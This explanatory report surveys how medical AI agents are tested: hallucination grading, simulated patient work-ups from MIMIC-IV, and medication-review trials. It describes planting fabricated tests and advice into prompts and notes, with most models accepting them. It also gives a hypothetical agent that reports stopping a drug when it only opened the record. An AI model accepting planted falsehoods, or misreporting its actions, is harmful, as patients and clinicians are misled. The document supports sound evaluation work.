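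The Augnito team argues that strict grading penalises the reasoning that makes a note useful, and that developers who train models against it will get incomplete notes. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* shows how odd the results of strict grading can be. An automated check found hallucinations at a rate of 40.6% in cancer summaries that human experts had written for lay readers, compared with 9.6% in scientific summaries by a model. The experts had probably added explanations that were not in the original papers. (The two sets of summaries came from different sources, so the comparison is rough.)

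However, similar averages don't show that the lenient grader and the annotators flagged the same claims. The lenient rules also accept "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs are normal. That phrase describes how the patient looked, and a person in distress can have normal vital signs, so some invented findings count as supported.

The case of the woman with high potassium shows how a reasonable inference can do harm. An agent might write "chronic kidney disease" because her eGFR is 28, and a lenient grader would probably accept it. But her record does not rule out acute kidney injury, and a doctor who reads "chronic" may not see an urgent need to send her to hospital.

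A workable rule is that a note should never include a test, measurement or examination that was only inferred, because these either took place or did not. The note can include an inferred diagnosis if the diagnosis is marked as an inference, for instance "possible chronic kidney disease, speed of decline unknown". Testers can then report unmarked inferences separately, and readers can choose whether to count them in the hallucination rate.

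### Planting a false detail

With CREOLA, testers wait for a model to make mistakes. A quicker method is to put something false in the prompt and see whether the model builds on it. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 300 vignettes, each containing one fabricated detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". An answer counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the fabricated detail.

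The rates for the six models ranged from 50% to 82%. The researchers then added a one-line caution to the prompt. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's wording less random, did not significantly help. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) later used the same design to test GPT-5.

| | Plain prompt | With a caution |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
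| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 8% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the caution and much better with it. It seems to fail mainly because it does not check for fakes unless told to, rather than because it cannot recognise them. Neither study covers models released in 2026, so current rates could be quite different.

These figures are a poor guide to how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use, because few real records mention tests that do not exist. In Kenyan clinics, for comparison, the hallucination rate was 3.4%. The design also needs a control, because an agent that rejected every unfamiliar term would score perfectly but would also reject genuine tests introduced after its training ended. Testers should therefore include rare but real tests and count how often the agent wrongly questions them.

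A more realistic variant uses false advice instead of fictitious tests. In a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* from February 2026, researchers added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real discharge notes. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that more than half of the models accepted at least some of these, including advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the study's size as nine models and over a million prompts, while heise online's *Medical False Statements* reports 20 models and 3.4 million queries. The variant matters for agents because they read notes written by other people and, increasingly, by other models, and an agent that trusts an invented ECG in last week's note will pass it on.

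#### Asking about things that do not exist

Testers can also ask directly about a fictitious treatment or device. Any detailed description must then be false, so there is no dispute about the right answer. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics in May and June 2026. Of these, 20 were about a fictitious subject, 25 were realistic clinical questions with a fabricated detail, such as a made-up bracket system in a list of real ones, and 55 contained nothing false.

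Errors that could change a treatment decision appeared in 29% of answers about fictitious subjects, 25% of answers to questions with a hidden fake, and 1.8% of answers to ordinary questions. The first two rates are similar, which suggests that models do not fail merely because a question is absurd. The rate for ordinary questions is lower partly because an answer could be scored as describing a fabricated treatment protocol only if the question contained a fake.

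### Asking models to spot fabrications

If models could reliably detect false medical statements, a second model could check an agent's notes before a doctor reads them. Med-HALT (2023) and MedHallu (2025) are well-known question sets for measuring medical hallucination. In MedHallu, a model is given a medical question with an answer and must judge whether the answer is true or hallucinated.

In *MEDFABRIC*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that two flaws have inflated detection scores, one of which is writing style. In MedHallu, people wrote the true answers and a language model wrote the false ones, so a detector can do well by recognising a model's prose. A simple classifier that used only surface features told the true answers from the false ones with 80% to 88% accuracy. Kwok and colleagues raise the same objection to Med-HALT, but these figures are for MedHallu.

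To remove the clue, they had GPT-4o rewrite the true answers and then make one small factual change to each, such as changing a number or replacing "with head injuries" with "without head injuries". This produced 646 pairs of nearly identical answers, on which the surface classifier did no better than chance.

The other flaw is that testers often give the detector the exact passage that settles the question. In real use, a search has to find the passage and may return the wrong one. Kwok and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false answers. Random guessing scores about 50%, and giving the same verdict every time scores 33%. With the correct passage, a strong model scored 91%. With no passage, the best detector, GPT-4o, scored 60%. With a wrong passage, the strong model fell to 35%, so it may have given nearly every answer the same verdict.

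So a detector with poor search can be worse than one with no search. The researchers had the detector abstain when the passage did not closely match the question, which raised the score from 61% to 74%. A person then has to check the abstentions, so a hospital would need to know how many there are.

The test is harder than everyday checking because an automated filter kept only fabrications that a model had wrongly preferred to the truth. Three annotators with biomedical training, whom the paper also calls expert clinicians, scored 53%. A later review of 120 pairs confirmed only 86% of the fabrications as real errors. The rest may not be errors, which would keep even an accurate detector from a perfect score. The models were also fairly old, and newer ones may know enough to need no passage. But the effect of the wrong passage is the study's most convincing result, because it was large and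 appeared in two benchmarks and in models of two sizes.

### Counting hallucinations by severity

Most hallucination rates give a made-up reference the same weight as a made-up treatment. Allaf and Ozcan tested whether this matters by sorting the hallucinations in their 500 orthodontic answers into tiers. The clinical tier holds those that could change a treatment decision, the operational tier those that waste time or money, and the epistemic tier those that only make an answer harder to verify, such as untraceable citations. (These are the researchers' own tiers, and they do not follow the World Health Organization's grades of harm.)

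In total, 449 answers (90%) contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13%) contained one in the clinical tier. The models' ranking by total hallucinations mostly reflected differences in their citations.

| Model | Answers with any hallucination | Without citations that software failed to check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% |
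| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% |

Llama gave almost 11 citations per answer, and the researchers could not find about half of them. Claude gave three per answer, and the researchers could not find about a sixth of those. The second column of percentages is lower because 78 answers had been classed as hallucinated solely due to failed database requests.

In the clinical tier, the models' rates ranged only from 10% to 16%, and no two models differed significantly. The data are too limited to rank the models by clinical errors, although Allaf and Ozcan write in their abstract that the two measures rank models differently. With 100 questions, the study had only a 56% chance of detecting a true difference of six percentage points. The models also tended to fail on the same questions, so the choice of questions affected the clinical rate more than the overall rate.

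The sevenfold gap between 90% and 13% depends on how the researchers defined a clinically important error. Across the six definitions they tried, the gap ranged from twofold to eightfold, so a hallucination rate without a severity breakdown is a poor guide to risk.

#### A worked example

Suppose a hospital compares two agents on 100 answers each. Agent A invents ten citations and makes no other errors. Agent B makes four errors. Three change a drug dose, and the fourth is a wrong date in the patient's family history.

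| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per 100 answers | 10 | 4 |
| Errors that change a dose | 0 | 3 |
| Weighted total, if a dose error counts 8 and the others 1 | 10 | 25 |

Agent B would change about 300 doses over 10,000 answers, even though it looks more than twice as safe by the plain rate. If a dose error counts *w* and every other error counts 1, Agent B's total is 3*w* + 1, which exceeds 10 whenever *w* is more than 3. The conclusion does not depend much on the exact weight, because few doctors would consider a wrong dose less than three times as bad as an untraceable reference.

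The hospital should still test more answers before it chooses. The difference between zero and three dose errors in 100 answers could easily be due to chance, and Agent A's true error rate could be as high as about 3%. Its citations also need attention, because a doctor who checks a dose will waste time looking for a paper that does not exist, and one who doesn't check may trust the dose because a paper seems to support it.

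### Faulty reasoning or missing knowledge

Kim and colleagues studied why models hallucinate. In part of the study, models ordered events, interpreted lab results and drew up differential diagnoses for case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians then marked the false statements. Asking models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations. Physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge. Models built for medicine often hallucinated more than recent general models, which also suggests that a lack of medical knowledge is not the main problem.

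The tasks partly explain this result. A published case report supplies nearly all the facts, so the remaining errors are largely in reasoning, and a task about the order of events makes timing errors more likely. Other tasks produce a different mix of errors. In CREOLA, 43% of the hallucinations were fabrications and only 10% concerned causes. In the GPT-4o summaries that MedCity News describes, reasoning and timing accounted for about a quarter of the errors. The figure from Kim and colleagues is good evidence about diagnosing from a complete case, but it probably does not hold for medical hallucinations in general.

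A physician who reads an answer also cannot see what caused an error in it. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* tested 14 models with damaging edits to the medical question or the written reasoning, such as reversing a negation. In 73% of cases, the reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. Removing the step-by-step reasoning did not lower accuracy either. A false step in the written reasoning may therefore have had no effect on the conclusion.

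Step-by-step reasoning is an uncertain remedy for hallucinations. It helped in the study by Kim and colleagues, but in CREOLA, hallucinations increased when GPT-4 extracted the facts first. Dividing the work among several agents may help more. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a paper on strokes, this lowered the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and reduced omissions.

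If 64% to 72% of an agent's hallucinations come from faulty reasoning, retrieval would remove at most 28% to 36% of them, even if it filled every gap in the agent's knowledge. Vollmer and colleagues saw a much larger drop with retrieval, but most of their questions were about facts in a guideline, where missing knowledge is the most likely cause of error. For the woman with kidney disease, retrieval could supply the rule against metformin below an eGFR of 30, but it would not help if the agent applied the rule to her old eGFR of 52.

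A low hallucination rate also doesn't prove that an agent read the evidence it was given. A model could guess that "the patient has type 2 diabetes and takes metformin" because this is true of so many patients. Gonehal, Wen and Novey point out in *The Hallucination Dependence Index* that two models can differ in clinical safety even if 87% of each model's claims are supported. They run the same prompts with and without the evidence and measure the share of hallucinations that the evidence removes.

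A hospital can run a similar test on its own cases by giving the agent each case with the right guideline passage, with no passage and with a wrong one. Some of the patients should be unusual, such as a woman with type 2 diabetes who has never taken metformin. If the agent's note lists metformin anyway, the agent was guessing.

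## Simulated cases in which the agent orders and interprets tests

Testers can only find out whether an agent will notice a missing ECG if they let it request one. In a simulated case, the agent starts with little more than the patient's complaint. When it requests the history, an examination, a laboratory test or a scan, software returns the result. The agent decides what to request next, when it has enough information, and what the diagnosis and treatment should be. In staged vignettes, the case writer decides what information comes next.

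Testers can therefore score the steps an agent takes as well as its diagnosis. If the case of the 71-year-old woman begins with "tired for two weeks, takes metformin and ramipril", the agent should order a blood test and an ECG and check her earlier kidney results. An agent that guessed "kidney disease" without measuring her potassium would have the right diagnosis but leave her in danger.

The software also needs a rule for tests that the real patient never had. It can report the result as unavailable, but this penalises an agent for ordering a sensible test that the real doctors skipped. Alternatively, a language model can make up a plausible result, which keeps the case going but may distort it.

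### The 2024 test on hospital records

In 2024, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues built such a simulation from the records of 2,400 emergency patients with acute abdominal pain (*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*). Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The records came from MIMIC-IV, a large anonymised database from a Boston hospital. Most of the studies below also use MIMIC-IV.

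Data-use terms ruled out commercial models, so the researchers ran the simulation with three open models based on Llama 2. The models averaged 59% to 68% correct diagnoses when given all the information at once, and 46% to 55% when they had to gather it themselves. The researchers also gave four hospital doctors all the information on 80 of the patients. The three German trainees averaged 87.5% correct diagnoses, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%.

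The models also chose tests and treatments poorly. One model requested a physical examination in only 64% of cases, although all the guidelines call for one. The model best at ordering blood tests requested pancreatic enzymes for only 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis and correctly diagnosed just 44% of those patients. The models failed to recommend emergency operations for some of the sickest patients.

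In a separate check, the researchers gave the models laboratory results with their normal ranges and asked whether each result was below, within or above its range. The models correctly classified only 24% to 77% of the high results and 27% to 70% of the low ones, compared with an average of 33% for guessing.

### Newer agents on the same hospital's records

These models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the design. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, including Hager, built a larger version with 10,000 cases and 19 diseases. The agent now has to name exactly what it wants, such as an examination of the abdomen or a particular blood test, whereas the 2024 tools returned whole blocks of notes. The larger models diagnosed 82% to 88% of cases correctly, and the small Qwen3.5 2B diagnosed 51%.

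The researchers kept only admissions with enough recorded evidence for a diagnosis, which could mean requiring an ECG for a suspected heart attack. This makes this version easier in one respect, because an agent would rarely meet a patient whose crucial test nobody had done.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 546 MIMIC-IV admissions covering the same four abdominal diseases and eight others. The same agent software, MIRA-v2, ran five times per case with each of three language models. The table shows the models' average accuracy for six of the diseases and for all twelve together.

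| Recorded diagnosis | Patients | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 148 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Cholecystitis | 129 | 81% | 86% | 91% |
| Diverticulitis | 54 | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Pancreatitis | 52 | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| Pneumonia | 21 | 37% | 52% | 53% |
| Bleeding around the brain | 7 | 23% | 34% | 40% |
| All twelve diseases | 546 | 86% | 90% | 92% |

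These cases differ from the 2024 ones, so better models may not explain the whole improvement. But the improvement is very large for the same diseases at the same hospital, and Bao and colleagues had excluded admissions whose history revealed the diagnosis. In an earlier study, four physicians diagnosed 78% of 290 admissions from the set that supplied most of these cases.

The averages depend heavily on the mix of diseases. Appendicitis and cholecystitis account for just over half of the patients, so an agent can average 90% and still miss most cases of a rarer emergency. Only seven patients had bleeding around the brain, so the rates for that condition are very uncertain, and a hospital would want to test many more such cases before relying on the average.

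### Hindsight in the case text

Building the cases from discharge summaries may also raise the scores. Doctors finish these summaries after they know the diagnosis, and they tend to include the symptoms that turned out to matter. The cases can therefore contain clues that nobody had picked out when the patient arrived.

In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured the effect using data on emergency patients from MIMIC-IV. Four fairly small language models read different texts about the same 1,053 patients and chose among 50 diagnosis groups.

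| Text about the patient | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Arrival record (complaint, vital signs, earlier illnesses) | 25.4% |
| Summary of the kind used in existing benchmarks | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Benchmark builders usually try to prevent leaks by removing the name of the disease. Hager's dataset replaces every mention of the main diagnosis with underscores, according to *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). But when Zhu and colleagues deleted the diagnostic terms from all three texts, the gaps stayed about the same. Other words, such as "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding in the gut), point to the answer.

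The gaps of 14 and 20 percentage points are upper limits on the effect of hindsight, because the arrival record also lacks the account the patient would have given. MIMIC-IV has no emergency doctor's notes from the patient's arrival, and a doctor might well have learned about the black stools by asking.

Hindsight also mattered less when agents could order tests. Six agents that could request up to eight real results scored 7 points higher with the benchmark-style summary, and 12.5 points higher with the discharge history, than with the arrival record, but their ranking barely changed. Simulated cases are therefore still useful for choosing between agents, but a simulated score of 90% does not imply the same score at the bedside. Subtracting 7 or 12.5 points from the results of Bao and colleagues would not give the bedside figure either, because the models, cases and list of possible diagnoses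 were different.

Zhu and colleagues also tested language models that simulate missing laboratory results. Telling these simulators the diagnosis made their results more revealing by at most 1.4 points, although builders often worry that a simulator that knows the diagnosis will leak it. A bigger problem was that some simulators made patients too typical of their disease. When a real result was unexpectedly normal for the disease, one simulator with the full case file replaced it with the typical abnormal result 61% of the time. In such a simulation, the invented ECG of the woman with high potassium would probably show the classic changes, although many people with a potassium of 6.1 have a normal tracing. An agent could then score well without learning to act on the potassium alone.

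### What it takes to read a laboratory result

In the 2024 check, the models only had to compare a number with a range, whereas a doctor reading the woman's results has to consider at least five things.

| What to check | Potassium of 6.1 | eGFR of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The number is the same in mmol/L and in the American mEq/L | The laboratory calculates it from creatinine, which would be roughly 1.9 in mg/dL but 165 in µmol/L |
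| Reference range | High, but so is 5.4, which is much less urgent | Low, but so is 31, at which she could still take a reduced dose of metformin in England |
| Trend | Her only reading, so there is no trend | Down from 52, a fall of 46% |
| Timing | A week-old sample says little about her potassium today | Misleading if her kidney function is changing quickly |
| Circumstances | Ramipril raises potassium, and a damaged sample can give a falsely high reading | Frail people often have little muscle, which can make the eGFR look too good |

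Timing is easy to get wrong because the eGFR looks like a direct measurement. It is calculated from creatinine, a waste product from muscle, and the formula assumes that the level in the blood is steady. After a sudden kidney injury, creatinine takes days to build up, so her kidneys could be filtering far less than the reported 28. If so, an agent that adjusted a drug dose to that figure would give her too much.

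A result can also be wrong before anyone reads it. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) reviews the use of AI to detect burst blood cells, samples from the wrong patient and contamination from a drip. Burst red cells release potassium, so the woman's true level could be normal. Laboratories look for mix-ups by comparing a new result with the patient's earlier ones, and a large fall in eGFR might be a reason to suspect one. In one study the review describes, trained staff were better than GPT-4 at recognising simulated contamination from a drip.

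An agent that knows about damaged samples could make a new mistake by dismissing the potassium of 6.1 as a false alarm. The test needs an urgent repeat whether the agent believes the first reading or not. Testers can check for this mistake with two versions of the case, only one of which includes a laboratory comment that the sample was damaged. The agent should order the repeat in both versions, but describe the high potassium as unconfirmed in the version with the comment.

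### Right diagnosis, unsafe route

An agent can read every result correctly in the end and still make dangerous decisions along the way. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* using 300 cases: 96 heart patients from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV and 108 written cases from several specialties.

The researchers replayed each case in stages. At every stage, they gave the AI system the results available by then and its own earlier decisions, but not the real doctors' opinions. It then recommended tests, treatment and whether the patient should stay in hospital. An automated grader rated the potential harm of each decision. Clinicians rated a sample of 300 complete runs, and the researchers used those ratings to correct the grader's figures.

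| Source of cases | Runs with an acceptable diagnosis that included a potentially harmful decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55% | 43% to 67% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76% | 60% to 88% |
| Written cases | 40% | 26% to 55% |

"Potentially harmful" here means moderate or severe potential harm. The table doesn't show which source has the hardest cases, because the two strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ran only on the Chinese hospital's cases. On those cases, GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of runs, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially harmful decision. About 59% of all its runs therefore reached an acceptable diagnosis without a potentially harmful decision (0.916 × 0.648).

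The most common failure at the Chinese hospital was omitting urgent actions, which made up 42% of failures. Settling on a diagnosis too early made up another 15%. The share of potentially harmful decisions rose from 23% at admission to 29% at the last decision before discharge, when hospital staff have the least time to catch a mistake.

The design helps explain how the AI system could reach a good diagnosis after making bad decisions. The system received the results of tests the real doctors had ordered, whether or not it had ordered them itself. If it did not order the woman's repeat potassium test on Monday, the result would still appear on Tuesday. In real use, unless a doctor intervened, the result might never appear, and the final diagnosis could be wrong.

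The exact percentages depend on who judges the harm. The grader rated 50% of all decisions as potentially harmful, but by the clinicians' standard only 23.5% were, and agreement between the two was low (kappa 0.21). In a pilot study, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors and agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa 0.16). The clinicians also knew the final diagnosis, which can make an omission look more obvious than it was, although they were told to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. A different panel could therefore produce a figure well above or below 55%. A hospital could make the figure easier to interpret by having the same panel rate its own doctors' decisions.

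#### Correcting an agent partway through

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when someone objects to a mistake. They took 150 first errors and continued each case from the same point with different feedback.

| Outcome | "Not accepted; reconsider" | Explanation of the problem and the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next stage | 25% | 74% |
| New, unrelated and potentially harmful problem within two stages | 20% | 30% |

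If a doctor only rejects the agent's plan for the woman, the agent would usually repeat the mistake. If the doctor explains that a potassium of 6.1 needs a repeat test within a day, the agent will probably order one. But it may then make a different mistake, such as still treating her potassium as high after the repeat comes back normal. Chen and colleagues suspect that systems keep applying a correction after the evidence has changed. Within two stages, only 40% of the explained corrections had resolved the error and led to a defensible decision without introducing a new potentially harmful problem.

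### Updating a judgement as evidence arrives

An agent that works for hours or days reads its own earlier conclusions along with new results. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested whether this helps. Models repeatedly estimated the risk that each of 2,000 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Each model made every estimate both with and without seeing its own previous estimate.

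For the main model, Qwen3-8B, seeing the previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of comparisons and more accurate in 30%. The average error also increased in all eight models tested. In another experiment, when the researchers kept the patient's data the same and changed only the previous estimate, from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26 points.

A doctor would also give some weight to an earlier estimate, because it may reflect something the current data do not show. But here the researchers had chosen the earlier estimate themselves, so it contained no information about the patient. Telling the model to look at the evidence first, or warning it that the earlier estimate might be wrong, did not make its new estimates more accurate.

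The estimated risk also rose by 45 points when the patient's breathing got much worse, but fell by only 26 when it improved by a matching amount. An agent that updates this way could be slow to recognise that a patient is recovering, which may lead to unnecessary treatment. These were small open models, though, and Qwen3-8B was hardly better than chance at predicting who would need a ventilator. Larger models may update better, but size did not consistently help among the models in the study.

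*SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a related problem with pairs of intensive-care patients whose data look alike. Only one patient in each pair has a particular disease, and the model has to answer yes for that patient and no for the other. GPT-4o judged 68% of individual patients correctly but got both patients right in only 37% of pairs. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 58% and 20%.

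Tossing a coin for each patient would get 25% of the pairs right, so Llama did worse than chance. This can happen when a model gives both patients the same answer, and the models in the study had a strong tendency to answer that the disease was absent. A similar bias would miss the emergency in the woman with high potassium. Some answers may have been marked wrong because the models saw only data from the first 24 hours in intensive care, while the answer key listed the diagnoses for the whole stay. The study compares separate patients, so it doesn't show whether a model would change its diagnosis when a new result contradicts it.

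The study by Bao and colleagues gives more direct evidence on that question. Alongside the language-model agents, they tested their own system, Decision2Care, which writes no text. At each step, a model gives every option a probability, and fixed rules carry out the most probable action. The researchers could therefore record the leading diagnosis after each result. The leading diagnosis from the history alone was wrong in about 156 of the 546 patients. The test results corrected it in about 124 of these, or roughly four-fifths, and replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one in only 4 patients.

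### Removing a source of information

A Decision2Care work-up takes about two seconds, while the language-model agents take over 90. This speed makes it practical to remove one kind of evidence from the finished chart and repeat the diagnosis.

| Evidence removed | Patients who had it | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | −24 points |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | −16 points |
| Pancreatic enzymes | 152 | −10 points |
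| Pancreatic enzymes, pancreatitis patients only | 37 | −54 points |

These losses are reassuring because they suggest that the diagnosis depended on the tests that guidelines recommend. Removing routine blood tests, the physical examination or the vital signs changed accuracy by no more than 1.3 points, but this information can still matter for safety. The woman's potassium might add little to a diagnosis of kidney disease, but it determines what her doctor has to do today. Testers should therefore also measure whether removing this information changes the recommended actions.

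A safe agent should become less confident when it has less evidence. Decision2Care's confidence normally passed a set threshold in about half of the patients. Without the history, that share fell to 35% and overall accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4%, but 97.5% of the diagnoses that still passed were correct. When the researchers replaced the decisive results with normal ones, only 4% passed and accuracy fell to 22%. This lower accuracy is hardly a failure, since a normal scan should count against appendicitis.

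In the main run with complete records, 4 of 269 confident diagnoses were wrong, and the researchers traced each to a single imaging report. One patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the system diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder without ordering a pancreatic enzyme test. When the researchers added the missing result, the system kept its wrong diagnosis, though its confidence fell below the threshold. A hospital that sent low-confidence cases to a doctor would have caught the error only if somebody had ordered the test.

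### Working inside a record system

In most of these simulations, the agent requests a test with a short command. In a hospital, it also has to find the right patient, open the right screen and enter the order correctly. MedAgentBench, an earlier benchmark, provides a virtual record system for testing such steps. *MedUIGym* (2026) describes a larger one with 15,739 tasks, in which agents read screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard as staff would.

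Testers can score what the agent did as well as what it wrote. An agent might tell the doctor that it has stopped a patient's ramipril when it only opened the medication list. A grader that read only the message would miss the error, but checking the record would show that the prescription is still active.

The same tasks can be run through direct software commands, with the same records and scoring. If an agent orders the repeat potassium by command but fails on screen, the problem is probably its handling of the software rather than its medical judgement. If it fails both ways, the developer should look at the medical decision first. Tasks that combined reading the chart, deciding on treatment and writing documentation remained difficult across the twelve models tested, and more reasoning effort helped on some tasks more than others.

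#### How errors add up

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. Suppose the woman's case takes eight steps, from opening her record to entering the last order, and the agent gets each step right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent would complete all eight steps correctly in 85% of cases (0.98⁸) and make at least one error for about one patient in seven.

Errors are often not independent, because some patients are harder than others. At one extreme, the agent could fail at every step for the same 2% of patients, such as those with records in a format it cannot read. Each step would be 98% reliable, and 98% of patients would have no errors. At the other extreme, no patient has more than one error, and the share without errors falls to 84% (1 − 8 × 0.02). The usual estimate of 85%, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case if the 98% reliability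 per step was measured in complete runs.

Developers may overestimate that figure if they test each step separately with correct information from the step before, because early mistakes carry over into later steps in a complete run. In Zeng and Zhang's experiment, earlier estimates similarly influenced later ones.

If the agent or a doctor catches half of the errors at each step before they affect the next one, the effective reliability of each step rises from 98% to 99%, and the share of error-free cases rises from 85% to 92%.

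In Chen and colleagues' study, cases from the Chinese hospital had an average of just under four decisions before the final one. If errors were independent, the error rates at each stage would lead to at least one potentially harmful decision in about two-thirds of runs. Among runs with an acceptable diagnosis, 55% had at least one. Those runs may have been safer than the rest, which could explain some of the difference, but errors may also cluster in the same patients. A hospital can check for clustering by counting errors per patient as well as per step. If most errors fall on a recognisable group, such as people with kidney disease, it can send those patients to a doctor from the start.

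## Runs on stored records of real patients

A simulated case usually has one recorded diagnosis for the agent to find, but many real patients in general practice have several long-standing conditions, drugs that different doctors started in different years, and gaps in their records. Testers can run a system on these records unchanged and have a clinician judge its advice. Nobody acts on the advice, so it can't harm the patients, but the test also can't show how the advice would have affected them.

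In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested an LLM's medication reviews on stored patient records. In a medication review, a doctor or pharmacist goes through everything a patient takes and looks for drugs to stop, start or change. The researchers, several of whom work for the British government AI team i.AI, had access to the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside in north-west England.

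### The patients and the system

The clearest prescribing errors are rare, so from a test set of 200,000 patients, the researchers picked 100 who had matched at least one prescribing safety indicator. These indicators are fixed rules for spotting risky prescriptions, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller for someone with a peptic ulcer. Another 100 patients matched no indicator but were similar to the first group in age, sex, number of drugs and recent contact with their practice. The researchers drew a further 100 at random from patients who matched no indicator, and the system had flagged half of these 100 as needing a change. They excluded 23 patients with poor data, which left 277.

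The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025 that they could run inside the secure environment holding the records. It received each patient's coded history in date order, including diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and hospital stays. It had no free-text notes and could not look anything up or ask questions. It answered in a single pass, so it was simpler than a medical agent. It returned a list of problems with the evidence for each, a proposed intervention, and a yes or no on whether the patient needed one.

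An experienced clinician then read each record next to the system's output, marked every listed problem as right or wrong, noted any problems missing from the list and judged the intervention.

### From a flag to a correct plan

The researchers scored the outputs at three levels, and a patient moved to the next level only after passing the previous one. The clinician found a problem in 206 of the 277 patients.

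| Level | Patients who passed | Share of the 206 |
|---|---|---|
| The system flagged the patient | 206 | 100% |
| It also identified all the problems correctly | 121 | 59% |
| It also proposed the correct intervention | 71 | 34% |

The system therefore had a sensitivity of 100%. It correctly raised no flag for 59 of the 71 patients without a problem, a specificity of 83.1%. Its output was fully correct for 130 patients (46.9%), but almost half of those patients needed no change. Among the patients who did need one, it produced a correct plan for 71, about a third.

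Many of the failed answers were partly right. Of the 85 patient cases that failed at the second level, 28 had a list that contained only real problems but left one out, and the other 57 had lists that mixed real problems with mistaken ones. At the third level, 46 interventions were partly right and only 4 were wrong. A pharmacist could still get some use from a partly right list, but would have to check the whole record to find out which parts to trust.

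### Five causes of failure

Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures, from 148 patients, into five causes.

Overconfidence accounted for 51. In 42 of these, the system acted when it should have gathered information first. For example, a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat was taking verapamil, which slows the heart but can worsen heart failure. The system recommended stopping it immediately. The clinician agreed that the combination was dangerous, but first wanted to know why the drug had been prescribed, since it was probably controlling her heart rate.

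In 49 failures, the system applied a standard rule without adjusting it to the patient. In one case, an 80-year-old woman with heart disease, kidney disease and severe frailty had come off aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker nine months earlier. The system treated each missing drug as an error and recommended restarting all four. The clinician considered the withdrawal appropriate end-of-life planning, though restarting the drugs could be good advice for a younger, fitter patient.

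Another 30 failures came from misunderstanding how British healthcare works. A 56-year-old woman had prescriptions for two strengths of ramipril, 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg. The system mistook these for a duplicate and recommended stopping the 1.25 mg tablet. Her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet contains.

Factual errors made up only 25 of the 178. The system got Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, wrong for three patients. It variously mistook the drug for the blood thinner clopidogrel, a calcium channel blocker and an opioid.

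In the remaining 23 failures, the system's recommendations had the right goal but an unsafe way of reaching it, which the researchers call process blindness. One patient with poorly controlled diabetes and an eGFR of 30 was taking 1,500 mg of metformin a day. The system recommended stopping it without suggesting a replacement, which would have worsened the patient's blood sugar control. Stopping the drug was also debatable, because British product information allows a reduced dose at an eGFR of exactly 30.

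#### Six contextual errors for every factual one

The researchers count every cause except factual error as a failure to reason about context. This gives 153 contextual errors and 25 factual ones, a ratio of about 6 to 1. They compare this with Kim and colleagues' finding that most medical hallucinations come from faulty reasoning, and conclude that better reference sources would not fix the main problem.

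The ratio depends on which failures count as missing knowledge. Of the 30 failures about British healthcare, 11 involved facts the model may not have known, such as which drugs hospitals supply directly. If those 11 do count, the ratio falls to about 4 to 1 (142 to 36). Even then, a perfect reference library would have prevented at most about a fifth of the failures, so the conclusion holds. The duplicate prescriptions are better evidence of poor reasoning, because the researchers had explained in the prompt that doctors often combine tablets to reach a dose.

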